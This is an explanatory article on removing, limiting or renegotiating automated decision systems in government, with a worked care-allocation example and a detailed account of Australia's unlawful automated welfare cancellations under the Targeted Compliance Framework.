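# Dismantling, constraining or renegotiating automated decision systems embedded in public administration

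## How automated decision systems become hard to remove from public services

Governments use automated decision systems to run welfare, tax, care and other public services. These computer programs make, or largely settle, official decisions about people or services, using either fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. They might approve a benefit claim, pick out a claim for a fraud check, or set how many hours of home care a disabled person gets. In March 2025 a British minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active. They had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel.

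When an automated decision system proves harmful or unlawful, a government can remove it, limit it, or change its aims and who sets its terms. Switching it off can hurt people who live on the payments it makes. Leaving it in place can make it impossible to change some years later. How serious either risk is depends a good deal on what else has come to rely on the system.

### What counts as an automated decision system

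Definitions of automated decision systems differ on borderline cases. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) defines them as technical systems "designed to help or replace human decision making". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal rules cover any system that assists or replaces human judgment at any point in an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision. The rules therefore cover a system that only gives the officer a score or summary, but not software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

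The Canadian cutoff determines which systems need an impact assessment and public reporting. It seems sensible for that purpose, but it is too narrow for the question of removal. Fixed-rule systems also have to be included, because millions of people can depend on a payment engine that only applies clear statutory rules.

In a fixed-rule system, people write every rule into the code. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems hand-coded and gives American benefits platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS as examples. Those platforms typically failed because someone had coded a rule wrongly or had distorted the policy while translating it into code. A rule that anyone can read may still do harm, and the paper gives the hypothetical example of one that refuses a benefit to people with more than six months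 of continuous unemployment, which could exclude women on maternity leave. Fixing such a system means finding the rule and rewriting it, but thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for a person to follow.

A learned score is a statistical model's estimate, based on past records, of how likely some outcome is. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each factor a weight, and auditors can read the weights. Even experts can't interpret some other models, so auditors can only test how they behave. The DWP's Advances Model, in use since around 2022, scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. The outcome depends not only on the score but also on where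 people set the threshold and what they decide to do about applicants above it.

An optimiser allocates a limited resource by searching for the division that makes some quantity as high or as low as possible. That quantity, which might be cost, waiting time or detected fraud, is its objective. A constraint is a limit the system may not cross, even if crossing it would improve the objective. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) points to a large research literature on learning allocation rules from data, and adds that many decision-makers rely instead on risk scores that they train separately. The two designs can also be combined by feeding the scores into the optimiser. An error in one person's score then takes hours or money from that person and, because the resource is limited, gives them to somebody else.

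### What holds a system in place

An automated decision system is embedded when other services, staff routines, laws or contracts depend on it, so that removing it disrupts them. Such systems become hard to remove mainly because law has been written into their code, staff have left, other systems use their output, and contracts with suppliers are in place.

Once programmers have translated a statute into software, the software determines how the law is applied to people, and it can drift from the statute. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, carried out by Deloitte in 2025, found no traceable link between the rules in the country's welfare-penalty software and the tests set by the legislation. It also found that years of hard-coded fixes had made further changes laborious and risky. Software can also prevent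 changes to the law. The Dutch VAT system is about forty years old and handles roughly €80 billion a year. In a letter to parliament of 17 March 2026, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, wrote that the system cannot accommodate large or structural changes to VAT. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that this blocked a VAT cut on fruit and vegetables that the coalition agreement had promised.

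Governments' claims that their IT systems prevent a policy change need checking, because they are convenient. In 2022 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's chancellor, said he had not raised benefits further partly because many of the systems allowed only one change a year. The Independent's *‘Computer says no’* reported that experts disputed this. In *IT constraints can shape policy design*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Tetlow agreed that the state pension is hard to adjust more than once a year and that older benefits such as Jobseeker's Allowance needed a few months' notice, but wrote that Universal Credit ran on a modern system that could change very quickly. When the pandemic arrived, the government immediately raised Universal Credit by £20 a week but gave the older benefits no similar increase. The constraint was real, but for most of these payments it meant a delay of months,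 and Tetlow concluded that Sunak had made a political choice.

Staffing also ties an agency to a system, but more slowly. After a system takes over casework, the officials who used to do it by hand retire or move on, and eventually so do the engineers who understand the code. The Dutch letter describes specialist knowledge of the old VAT technology as increasingly scarce, both inside the tax authority and on the labour market. It also mentions a considerable number of employees who work full time retyping messages that the system has failed to process. Their jobs exist because of the system's faults, and a diagram of the software would not show this form of dependence.

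In Britain, outsiders often hold the knowledge of how a system works from the start. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) put public spending on digital technology and data at £26 billion in 2023, of which 55% went to contractors, consultants and managed-service firms and less than 20% to permanent staff. The review adds that temporary staff make it harder to retain institutional knowledge. The government's guidance *Managing legacy technology* warns that organisations may not fully understand their own systems because they have lost corporate knowledge of the older ones. An agency in that position cannot be sure what would stop working if it switched a system off.

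An automated system is also hard to remove when other systems depend on it. An eligibility result in one database may give someone access to a second benefit in another, and a fraud flag may start an investigation file elsewhere. According to the review, many British public bodies have no standard way to connect software, so they build a separate link for each pair of systems. Anyone removing one system has to find all of its links. Some of these are manual: staff who handle online applications for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, re-enter the details into several separate older systems.

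Contracts can bind a government before a system is in use. In March 2025 the Dutch tax authority signed a contract with an American company, Fast Enterprises, for a replacement VAT system. A year later the system was not in use, but the state secretary told parliament that ending the contract would have legal and financial consequences. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare in Europe, found that private firms often provide the underlying infrastructure, and warned that heavy reliance on a few companies such as Microsoft and Amazon leaves public bodies with little access to alternatives. Agencies that build on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, tend to increase this dependence. Rystrøm and colleagues note that an outside company often trains the model, and that many such models need specialised hardware that agencies access through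 a cloud provider.

A system can be hard to remove without being old. The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, revised in August 2026, classifies a system as legacy if its continued use creates a persistent, unacceptable burden or risk, whatever its age. Its seven criteria include lapsed contracts, too few people with the necessary knowledge, and reliance on another legacy system, so it overlaps heavily with the ties above, but a well-run system can be deeply embedded without being legacy. The 2025 review, which used an earlier and narrower definition, estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26% a year before. This is only a rough indication of how common these conditions are for automated decision systems, because the figure covers government IT in general and rests mostly on estimates. About 15% of the organisations surveyed could not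 estimate the size of their legacy estate at all.

### Three options and two dangers

Dismantling a system means permanently ending its use, with or without a replacement. A pause leaves the software, the contract and the staff routines in place. Published counts of abandoned systems often combine the two and include systems that never started. Redden and colleagues found 61 systems that governments had paused or cancelled, many of them in policing. Only 31 had been in use. Eighteen cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, nine ended after a pilot, and three stopped during development. Ending a pilot is weak evidence of what it takes to remove a system that people depend on. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, argues that even after a live system is shut down, biased decisions and workflow dependencies can outlast the model and the contract.

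Constraining a system means keeping it but limiting what it may decide, through law, design or human review. In human review, an official checks the automated result and can change it before or after it takes effect, not just pass it along. The aim is often to preserve discretion, an official's legal power to decide either way after weighing a person's circumstances. British lawmakers have long tried to combine automation with discretion. The Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions but, as Counsel reads it, presumes that a human is responsible for how the computers operate.

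Legal constraints may not cover the systems that are hardest to remove. Canada's directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and to older ones only after significant modification. Extending an old system to a new group of clients would bring it under the rules, which gives a department some reason to leave it unchanged.

Renegotiating a system means keeping it but changing its objective, its contract, or who has a say in both. In 2026 the Dutch government was trying to renegotiate the contract for its VAT software. It was asking Fast Enterprises to widen the conditions under which an independent party would release the source code to the tax authority, and was studying whether the authority could take over running the servers. Neither step would change how the software calculates VAT. A fixed-rule system has no objective to optimise, so renegotiation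 concerns the contract, the policy behind the rules, or who can rewrite those rules.

Opponents of dismantling an automated decision system usually warn of cascading failure, in which a breakdown in one service spreads to others that depend on it. The term comes from the study of networks. Ruhl's *Governing Cascade Failures in Complex Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* defines it as the failure of one or a few parts triggering failures in other parts.

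The usual worry about keeping a system is lock-in, where changing or leaving it has become too expensive or disruptive for the people formally entitled to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper mostly about far larger risks, describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. On that account, what matters is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice.

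An automated system is hard to remove when the agency has no fallback, meaning another way of delivering the service that is ready for use when the system is off. A retired paper procedure is not a fallback if nobody remembers how to run it. In a staged withdrawal, the agency removes the system one function at a time, and only after a working fallback for that function is in place.

### A worked example: 100 hours of care

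In an invented case, a care service has 100 hours a week to divide among three clients, A, B and C, with a maximum of 50 hours each. Assessors have scored the benefit of an hour of care at 5 points for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. An optimiser that maximises the total score gives 50 hours each to A and B and none to C, for a total of 50 × 5 + 50 × 4 = 450 points.

Suppose C complains, and the service adds a constraint that everyone must get at least 20 hours. The optimiser now gives A 50 hours, B 30 and C 20, for a total of 250 + 120 + 20 = 390 points. This is 60 points lower than before, because 20 hours moved from B, who gains 4 points an hour, to C, who gains 1. The service could not raise the minimum to 40 hours each, because that would take 120 hours, more than it has.

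Suppose instead that the service renegotiates the objective. After talks with C's family, it decides that C's score was too low and raises it to 4.5. C now ranks above B, so the optimiser gives A and C 50 hours each and B none. This settles the complaint, but the person without care is now B, who may not have been part of the talks. A small change in a score can have this effect. If C's score had been raised only to 3.9, the division would have stayed the same, but at 4.1 B would already have lost all care.

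The system's own total would not show that anything was wrong, either. On the new scores it is 250 + 225 = 475, which is higher than the original 450 even though the service has added no hours. On the original scores, the same division is worth 300.

Dismantling the system returns the decision to caseworkers, so a proposal to do so is incomplete until it states the rule they will follow. If they split the hours equally, each client gets 33⅓. If they serve people in the order they applied, and C applied first and A second, B gets nothing. If they keep using last month's list out of habit, C again gets nothing, even with no software involved.

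| What the service does | A | B | C | Total on the original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the optimiser alone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Constrains: at least 20 hours each | 50 | 30 | 20 | 390 |
| Renegotiates: C's score becomes 4.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Renegotiates and keeps the 20-hour floor | 50 | 20 | 30 | 360 |
| Dismantles: equal shares | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 333⅓ |
| Dismantles: order of application (C, A, B) | 50 | 0 | 50 | 300 |

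A constraint of this kind protects everyone, including people nobody had in mind when writing it, and the trade-off is visible. A new objective can change who loses. The difference is clearest in the fourth row, where the same rise in C's score leaves B with 20 hours instead of none because the floor is in place.

A more careful objective would do better than the crude one. If the service valued C's first 20 hours at 4.5 and C's further hours at 1, the optimiser would allocate 50, 30 and 20 hours, the same division as under the constraint. But B would still have no guarantee. If B's score fell below 1 at the next assessment, those 30 hours would go to C, whereas a floor would keep B at 20.

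The 60-point loss is also correct only if the original scores were right. If an hour of care was really worth 4.5 points to C, the optimiser's first answer was a mistake. With that score, the floor raises the total from 450 to 460. Correcting the score instead raises it to 475 but still leaves B with nothing, so the service would have to decide whether the extra 15 points justify that.

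## Australia's automated welfare penalties, paused and restarted, 2018 to 2026

Officials, auditors and welfare groups in Australia have argued for dismantling, constraining and renegotiating the Targeted Compliance Framework, which is still in use. It penalises unemployed people who miss tasks required for income support, and it relies on a large, mostly automated computer system. The government began pausing parts of the framework in July 2024 and restarted two of them on 26 October 2026.

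The framework began on 1 July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the penalty software. Services Australia, which pays benefits, decides on the heaviest penalties. Most job seekers deal day to day with contracted outside organisations called employment services providers. Providers are supposed to help people find work, but they also report people who miss appointments.

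The tasks, known as mutual obligations, include agreeing to a job plan, applying for jobs and attending appointments. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) put the number of people with these obligations at 641,135 a month in the last quarter of 2024. Most have little other money. The main unemployment benefit ordinarily paid about $715 to $837 a fortnight in mid-2025, according to *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two investigations by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. One estimate put the poverty line for a single adult at $978 a fortnight.

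### Demerits, zones and an automatic cancellation

Everyone starts in the Green Zone. When someone misses a task, the provider decides whether they had a valid reason, such as illness or domestic violence. If they had none, the provider records a demerit and the person moves into the Warning Zone. A demerit lasts six months. After three, the provider interviews the person to see whether they can manage their tasks, and after five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. People who can't manage their tasks go back to the Green Zone. Those who reach five demerits and can manage them enter the Penalty Zone.

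In the Penalty Zone, a person loses one week's payment for the first missed task and two weeks' payment for the second. The third ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. A person who goes three months without a failure returns to the Green Zone.

DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* also sets out a shorter route to losing a payment. Someone who misses a task has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage. If they do neither, their payment goes on hold, and they have four weeks from the date of a notice to meet the reconnection requirement it contains. They receive the held money in full if they comply, but otherwise they can lose the payment without ever having been in the Penalty Zone.

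A suspension delays money, while a reduction or cancellation takes it away. The government stopped cancellations but left hundreds of thousands of people facing suspensions.

At a person's third failure in the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia official always decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official rejected the excuse and recorded a failure, the software cancelled the payment at once, without anyone deciding whether to cancel it. This automatic cancellation turned out to be unlawful from April 2022. Until then, the law said that the department "must" impose the penalty once the official had rejected the excuse.

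### From "must" to "may"

An amending act that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". Even after rejecting the excuse, an official now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in that person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software. DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had planned no change in process because it had intended the amendment to reflect existing practice. Its policy team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how automatic the process was. The lawyers, who had never meant the amendment to support automated decisions, assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied.

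Services Australia noticed the missing "must". In April 2021 it asked DEWR for details and said a meeting on the question was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes rather than change them. A month later the bill was in Parliament. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia had raised the matter again.

DEWR had some basis for its belief, because the explanatory memorandum also reflected an intention to leave processes alone. But the same memorandum described a wide discretion, and officials had to follow the act. The cancellations were unlawful because neither the official nor the software considered the person's circumstances before ending the payment. Using a computer was not itself unlawful, since social security law lets the department's secretary, its most senior official, arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

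The agencies' routine checks were badly suited to catching this. DEWR tested its software against written business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but both agencies believed the law supported these decisions.

Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the second investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average only 16% of people using the provider-based service from October 2022 to June 2024. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or difficulty with reading, that an official using the new discretion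 could have taken into account.

### Ten months to pause the cancellations

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It received the final advice in September 2024.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not insist that DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when DEWR knew only that there was a legal risk. But the March draft gave DEWR enough information to act well before July. The Ombudsman concluded that by continuing, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself. The agencies had made about 37 of these cancellations a month on average. If the rate was steady, the ten months account for more than a third of the total.

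The department was also slow to tell people. It briefed the Ombudsman on 27 November 2024, mentioned possible errors in a statistical release the next day, and made a fuller statement to a Senate committee on 26 February 2025. Earlier that month, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that one more missed task might end their payment, although those cancellations had been on hold since July 2024.

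The 2022 act required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility in employment services. The act set no deadline, and DEWR worked on a draft through 2022 and 2023. It deferred the framework after the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated debt scheme, reported in July 2023, because it wanted the framework to be consistent with planned government-wide rules on automated decisions.

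The Ombudsman understood that reason but did not accept the delay, because DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR also argued that the draft mostly wrote existing protections into law, but this was weak reassurance because the unlawful cancellations went undetected under those protections for well over a year. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when it restarted some of the penalties the following month.

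### What Deloitte found in the software

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to check the system against law and policy. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) describes the missing link between the software's rules and the legislation, and also shows that DEWR could no longer readily explain what its system did. DEWR's documents listed more than 370 business rules, but they mixed rules about job seekers with rules that only kept the software running. Staff had to reverse-engineer how the system had handled an individual person's case.

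Deloitte also received no record of any human decision-making, although the law required officials to exercise discretion. DEWR therefore could not show Deloitte that anyone had used that discretion properly. The Ombudsman's staff did observe Services Australia officials interviewing job seekers for these decisions, so the lack of records does not prove that officials made no decisions.

The code had deteriorated partly for lack of money. DEWR had no dedicated budget for maintaining the system, and its programmers often hard-coded urgent changes instead of using the engine built to handle the rules. Over the years they accumulated thousands of lines of duplicate, conflicting and needlessly complex code. Deloitte accepted that funding was a constraint but did not think it explained all the damage.

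Deloitte examined three incidents that had affected at least 1,326 people, and traced two of them to the original 2018 design. The programmers had translated the policy into code incorrectly, and the code ran as written. Deloitte said this made it more confident that the system was technically stable but less confident in the rules it applied.

The other incident began with fixes that DEWR released in August and September 2023 for faults that had kept people in the Penalty Zone too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. The fixes introduced a new fault that kept some people in the Penalty Zone even after DEWR had removed a demerit. It led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people, and DEWR released a fix in April 2024. Deloitte blamed the tangled code and the department's failure to follow its own testing procedures.

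The two investigations disagree about when the older faults were first noticed. Deloitte wrote that they went undetected for more than five years. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's timeline, DEWR's IT staff identified one in April 2020 and another in June 2021, after a policy change in December 2020. If that timeline is right, DEWR left a known fault in place for more than three years. According to *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, a report by the news site InnovationAus, the department has had to repay more than $1.2 million to 1,280 people because of such faults.

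DEWR also had trouble stopping the system. On 24 September 2024 it paused cancellations under the four-week reconnection rule, after finding that the software counted the four weeks from the wrong date. Another 45 people lost their payments after the pause. DEWR told Deloitte that its internal processes had gone wrong and that it had added daily manual checks. It was also manually holding back cancellations for persistent failures.

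The 45 cancellations show that a pause of this kind can fail to stop every cancellation, but they were few compared with the number before the pause. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement by five welfare and legal groups dated 19 October 2026, reports that more than 80,000 people's payments had ended under the rules in question in a single year before the pause. At that rate, the software would have cancelled about 20,000 payments in a quarter without the pause.

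Deloitte also had to correct its own work. It reissued both review documents on 26 September 2025 to fix errors in citations and reference entries and a faulty summary of a court case, Amato. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another set of corrections to the Final Report on 3 February 2026. The September version of the Statement of Assurance also gives a wrong monthly average of 48,667 suspended people, because it divides the three-month total of 194,670 by four instead of three.

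Deloitte maintained in September that the corrections did not affect its findings. This is plausible for its findings about the software, which rest on the code, departmental documents and interviews, and the Ombudsman separately found that the discretion was missing. Deloitte's comparison with other countries probably depends more on published literature, so it deserves more caution. *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reported that Deloitte placed Australia behind the other countries in all six categories it compared, and found that they used more human judgment and aimed their checks at higher-risk cases.

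### Which penalties stopped

DEWR's pages show that it paused particular legal powers, starting in July 2024, and left the most common penalty running. The press sometimes described the whole system as switched off. Garbutt-Young, in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*, a report for the news agency AAP, wrote that the system had been on pause since 2025 and would be offline for several months.

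| Power | When DEWR paused it | Position after 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a payment for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused, expected back in early 2027 |
| Cancel a payment for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed |
| Cancel a payment over the loss of a job through the person's own conduct | 5 March 2025 | Still paused, expected back in early 2027 |
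| Reduce a payment for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused, expected back in early 2027 |
| Suspend a payment for refusing or not starting suitable work | By August 2026 | Resumed |
| Cancel a payment for refusing or not starting suitable work | By August 2026 | Still paused, expected back in early 2027 |
| Suspend a payment for other missed tasks | Never | Continues |

In December 2025, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* listed only reductions and cancellations as paused. The department's later statements add one kind of suspension, for refusing work or not starting a job. Ordinary suspensions continued on a large scale. The 194,670 people in Deloitte's count had their payments suspended in the last quarter of 2024, when both main kinds of cancellation were already paused. In August 2025, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) objected that hundreds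 of thousands of people were still having payments suspended each quarter.

A suspension can be serious for someone with no savings, even if the money arrives later. In the Penalty Zone, suspensions were automatic. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in December 2025 that this undermined people's ability to challenge a penalty, and recommended that they ideally have five days to respond first. Deloitte's review revealed less about suspensions. The Antipoverty Centre, which campaigns for welfare recipients, complained in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence* that the review's scope had left out inconsistencies in how providers applied them.

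### The department's case for restarting

DEWR wanted to constrain the system and then bring it back in stages. On 4 August 2026 its secretary, Duggan, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to restart each paused power only once satisfied that the software and the decision-making would comply with the law. Its main argument was the constitutional one that Parliament had enacted the penalties, so the department had to administer them and do so lawfully.

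This is a good reason to fix the system, since officials cannot repeal an act, but a weaker reason for urgency, because DEWR had already paused some of the penalties for two years. Duggan's statement linked the repairs to helping people find work but gave no evidence that job seekers had searched less for work during the pause.

The two powers that resumed in October were the ones DEWR considered ready. For reconnection cancellations, it corrected the dates used to count the four weeks, made sure the software sent the notices, and rewrote them to explain what people had to do, by when, and how to seek a review. Duggan told a Senate committee that the remaining powers need more substantial changes to software and procedures, as well as training for human decision-makers. In December 2025 the government had announced $44 million for repairs, safeguards and compensation, most of it for human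 decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Duggan expected the remaining powers to resume in the first quarter of 2027 and promised another update before the end of 2026.

Restarting first the power that was easier to repair makes engineering sense, but that power had affected far more people. By the advocates' figure, the reconnection rule had ended over 80,000 payments in a year, while fewer than 500 a year had been unlawfully cancelled for persistent failures. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) objected that the restarted rule lets payments end without human oversight. DEWR's account of its repairs describes better dates and notices, and Duggan mentioned better guidance for decision-makers, but neither describes an official reviewing each case before the payment stops.

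Adding officials would not solve everything either, because an official with proper discretion but a nearly empty file can easily make the same mistake as the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman observed interviews in which Services Australia staff had little more than generic notes from the provider. In the third quarter of 2024, 61% of decisions that a person could not manage their tasks relied on information the person had only just disclosed. The outcome depended heavily on how well people could explain private problems to a stranger.

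### The advocates' case for abolition

The welfare group ACOSS demanded the framework's removal in March 2025, when DEWR announced further pauses over failures affecting more than 10,000 people. In August 2025, a larger coalition also demanded its removal and asked for an immediate end to suspensions, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Damning Ombudsman report shows government must stop Centrelink payment suspensions*.

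The joint statement of 19 October 2026 came from Economic Justice Australia, Inclusion Australia, ACOSS, the National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Service and the Antipoverty Centre. All five were members of the reference group that DEWR set up to advise it on the framework. They called on the government to remove the framework immediately, including suspensions, and to give full back-pay and compensation to everyone affected by unlawful decisions.

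Some of the groups' arguments were about whether the repairs had worked. They wrote that DEWR had not adequately shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on its customer service line for help with unfair penalties. DEWR could in principle answer these objections with better evidence and more staff.

The Antipoverty Centre and its co-signatories objected mainly to the policy itself. They opposed all compulsory activities for people on benefits and argued that financial penalties deepen poverty without helping anyone into work, so they considered the penalties harmful even if software applied them perfectly. Kate Allingham, who heads Economic Justice Australia, signed the same demand for abolition but also argued more narrowly that decisions about payments people live on need human beings who take adequate time to understand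 the person's circumstances. A constrained system could meet that requirement if the government paid for enough officials.

In May 2026 the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, announced that the government would also change some of the obligations the system enforces. She said the existing ones took too much time and the new approach would be fair and proportionate. Deloitte similarly criticised the framework for presuming bad faith and for escalating penalties in the same way regardless of a person's history. ACOSS thought the government was sending the opposite message by restarting the old penalties in the meantime.

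Responsibility for choosing between these options remained unclear. The Antipoverty Centre reported that Rishworth, when asked about the framework, called its legality "a matter for the secretary". Duggan pointed to Parliament. The secretary can hold back penalties, but abolishing them would require ministers and Parliament to change the act.

### How many unlawful cancellations, and who gets paid

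The size of any back-pay bill depends on how many people had payments cancelled illegally, which is disputed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's figure of 964 covers only people who lost payments under the rule on persistent failures. Economic Justice Australia estimates that roughly 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally, a figure Allingham repeated in the joint statement. The Ombudsman noted concerns about the reconnection rule, citing press coverage of an estimate of more than 300,000, but did not investigate those cancellations.

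The larger figure is at least arithmetically plausible. DEWR traces the date fault to December 2020 and paused the reconnection cancellations in September 2024. At 80,000 cancellations a year, that comes to about 300,000. The larger figure is close to what the total would be if practically every cancellation under the rule in those years were unlawful.

It is harder to say how many of those people lost money because of the fault. According to the Ombudsman's first report, the software gave people two days too few to reconnect. Anyone who would have called in those two days lost a benefit they were entitled to keep, but the error made no difference to someone who had already found a well-paid job and did not intend to reconnect. DEWR's repair to the notices also suggests that some people never received one, in which case they lost much more than two days.

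DEWR has mostly tied compensation to loss. For the 964 people, it decided to repay only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, which means that about two-thirds of the group would have kept their payments by the department's own test. By then, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each.

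The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People had to find old records, sometimes more than three years after the event, to challenge a refusal or claim for further losses such as borrowing costs. DEWR's first letters did not give the date of the cancellation. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have asked people about all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay.

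DEWR accepts claims for reconnection cancellations if the payment ended between 7 December 2020 and 31 December 2025. In October 2026 it began sending invitations in batches to people who, according to its data, were most likely to qualify, and warned that an invitation did not guarantee any money. It planned to check whether people had found a job, earned too much to qualify or moved to another benefit. Full back-pay for everyone, as the advocates demanded, would spare people from having to prove old losses but would also go to some who had lost nothing.

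## The case for dismantling

Some harms come from an automated decision system's purpose, so fixing the software doesn't remove them. A formula built to cut home care will still cut it after programmers have removed every error. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about surveillance technology, which can still contribute to large-scale imprisonment and family separation when it works better. The paper uses "repair" for attempts to improve a system and "abandonment" for a decision to stop developing or using it because of its harms.

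Some owners have been fairly open about such purposes. Johnson and colleagues found that some organisations valued automation because they thought nurses had "too much empathy" to cut care hours, or that leasing agents had too much to raise rents. Such organisations would be unlikely to want a repair that restored empathy to these decisions.

Repair can also make a harmful programme look respectable. An agency that has tested its software for bias or published its rules can present the whole programme as fair, even if nobody has asked whether it should be cutting disabled people's care hours at all.

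Opponents also have a reason not to wait. Johnson and colleagues found that owners gave up stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than systems embedded in a bureaucracy. If a government spends five years repairing a system, staff and other software may become more dependent on it in that time.

The argument about purpose covers only systems that people would still have good reason to object to if the software never made a mistake. Repairing such a system won't satisfy them. For other harmful systems, the case for dismantling has to rest on something else, such as the agency's poor record of getting the software right.

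### What led governments to stop

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, investigated why governments had paused or cancelled automated decision systems. In 2020 they asked researchers and civil society groups in several countries for examples, and searched press reports, government documents and websites. Of the 61 cases they found, 33 were in North America. Across all 61, 32 involved policing and law, and 12 involved detecting benefit fraud. They studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

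Most cancellations had more than one cause, so the counts below add up to 147.

| Factor in the decision | Cases, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
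| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The most common factor was that officials doubted the system worked. This is weak support for the argument about purpose, because a government that drops a tool because it works badly may look for a better one. Officials' own worries about privacy or fairness played a part in only 13 cases.

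Outside pressure mattered more once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that governments had deployed, 17 had drawn investigative or critical press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. The press figures are probably a little high, since a search that relies partly on press reports will tend to find cancellations that the press covered. Nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action" were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, so at most ten involved lawsuits or formal complaints.

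Johnson and colleagues included both failed and successful campaigns. They reviewed three databases of AI incidents in the second half of 2023, consulted experts and ran extra searches for cases outside the West. Their final set had 40 public and commercial systems, 24 of which had been abandoned by their owners.

That is 60%, but it isn't a success rate for campaigns in general. The researchers searched in English, chose cases that were well documented publicly, and stopped adding cases once they were learning nothing new. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it. PredPol, a product for predicting where crime would happen, therefore counts as abandoned even though its maker still had contracts with dozens of American cities after others had cancelled theirs.

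They divide a campaign into six phases. People learn that a system exists or is doing harm (discovery). Critics gather evidence about it (diagnosis), publicise what they find (dissemination) and argue with its owner (dialogue). A court, a legislature or the owner then decides whether to abandon the system (decision). If it is abandoned, the owner winds it down and people may seek redress (death). Campaigns often skip phases or go back to earlier ones.

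Seven factors affected whether a system was shut down and how fast. Critics did better when the people affected used the system themselves and so knew about it, when its owner had stated its purpose clearly enough for them to challenge it, when few other systems depended on it, and when the public had heard about it early. They also did better when outsiders could test the system, when the press took an interest, and when lawmakers were willing to pass new rules. Press coverage could work quickly, as in Oregon, where the human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment and decided to stop it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

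Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Campaigns that needed a court or regulator took much longer, often several years, and were expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes, spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over a home-care formula.

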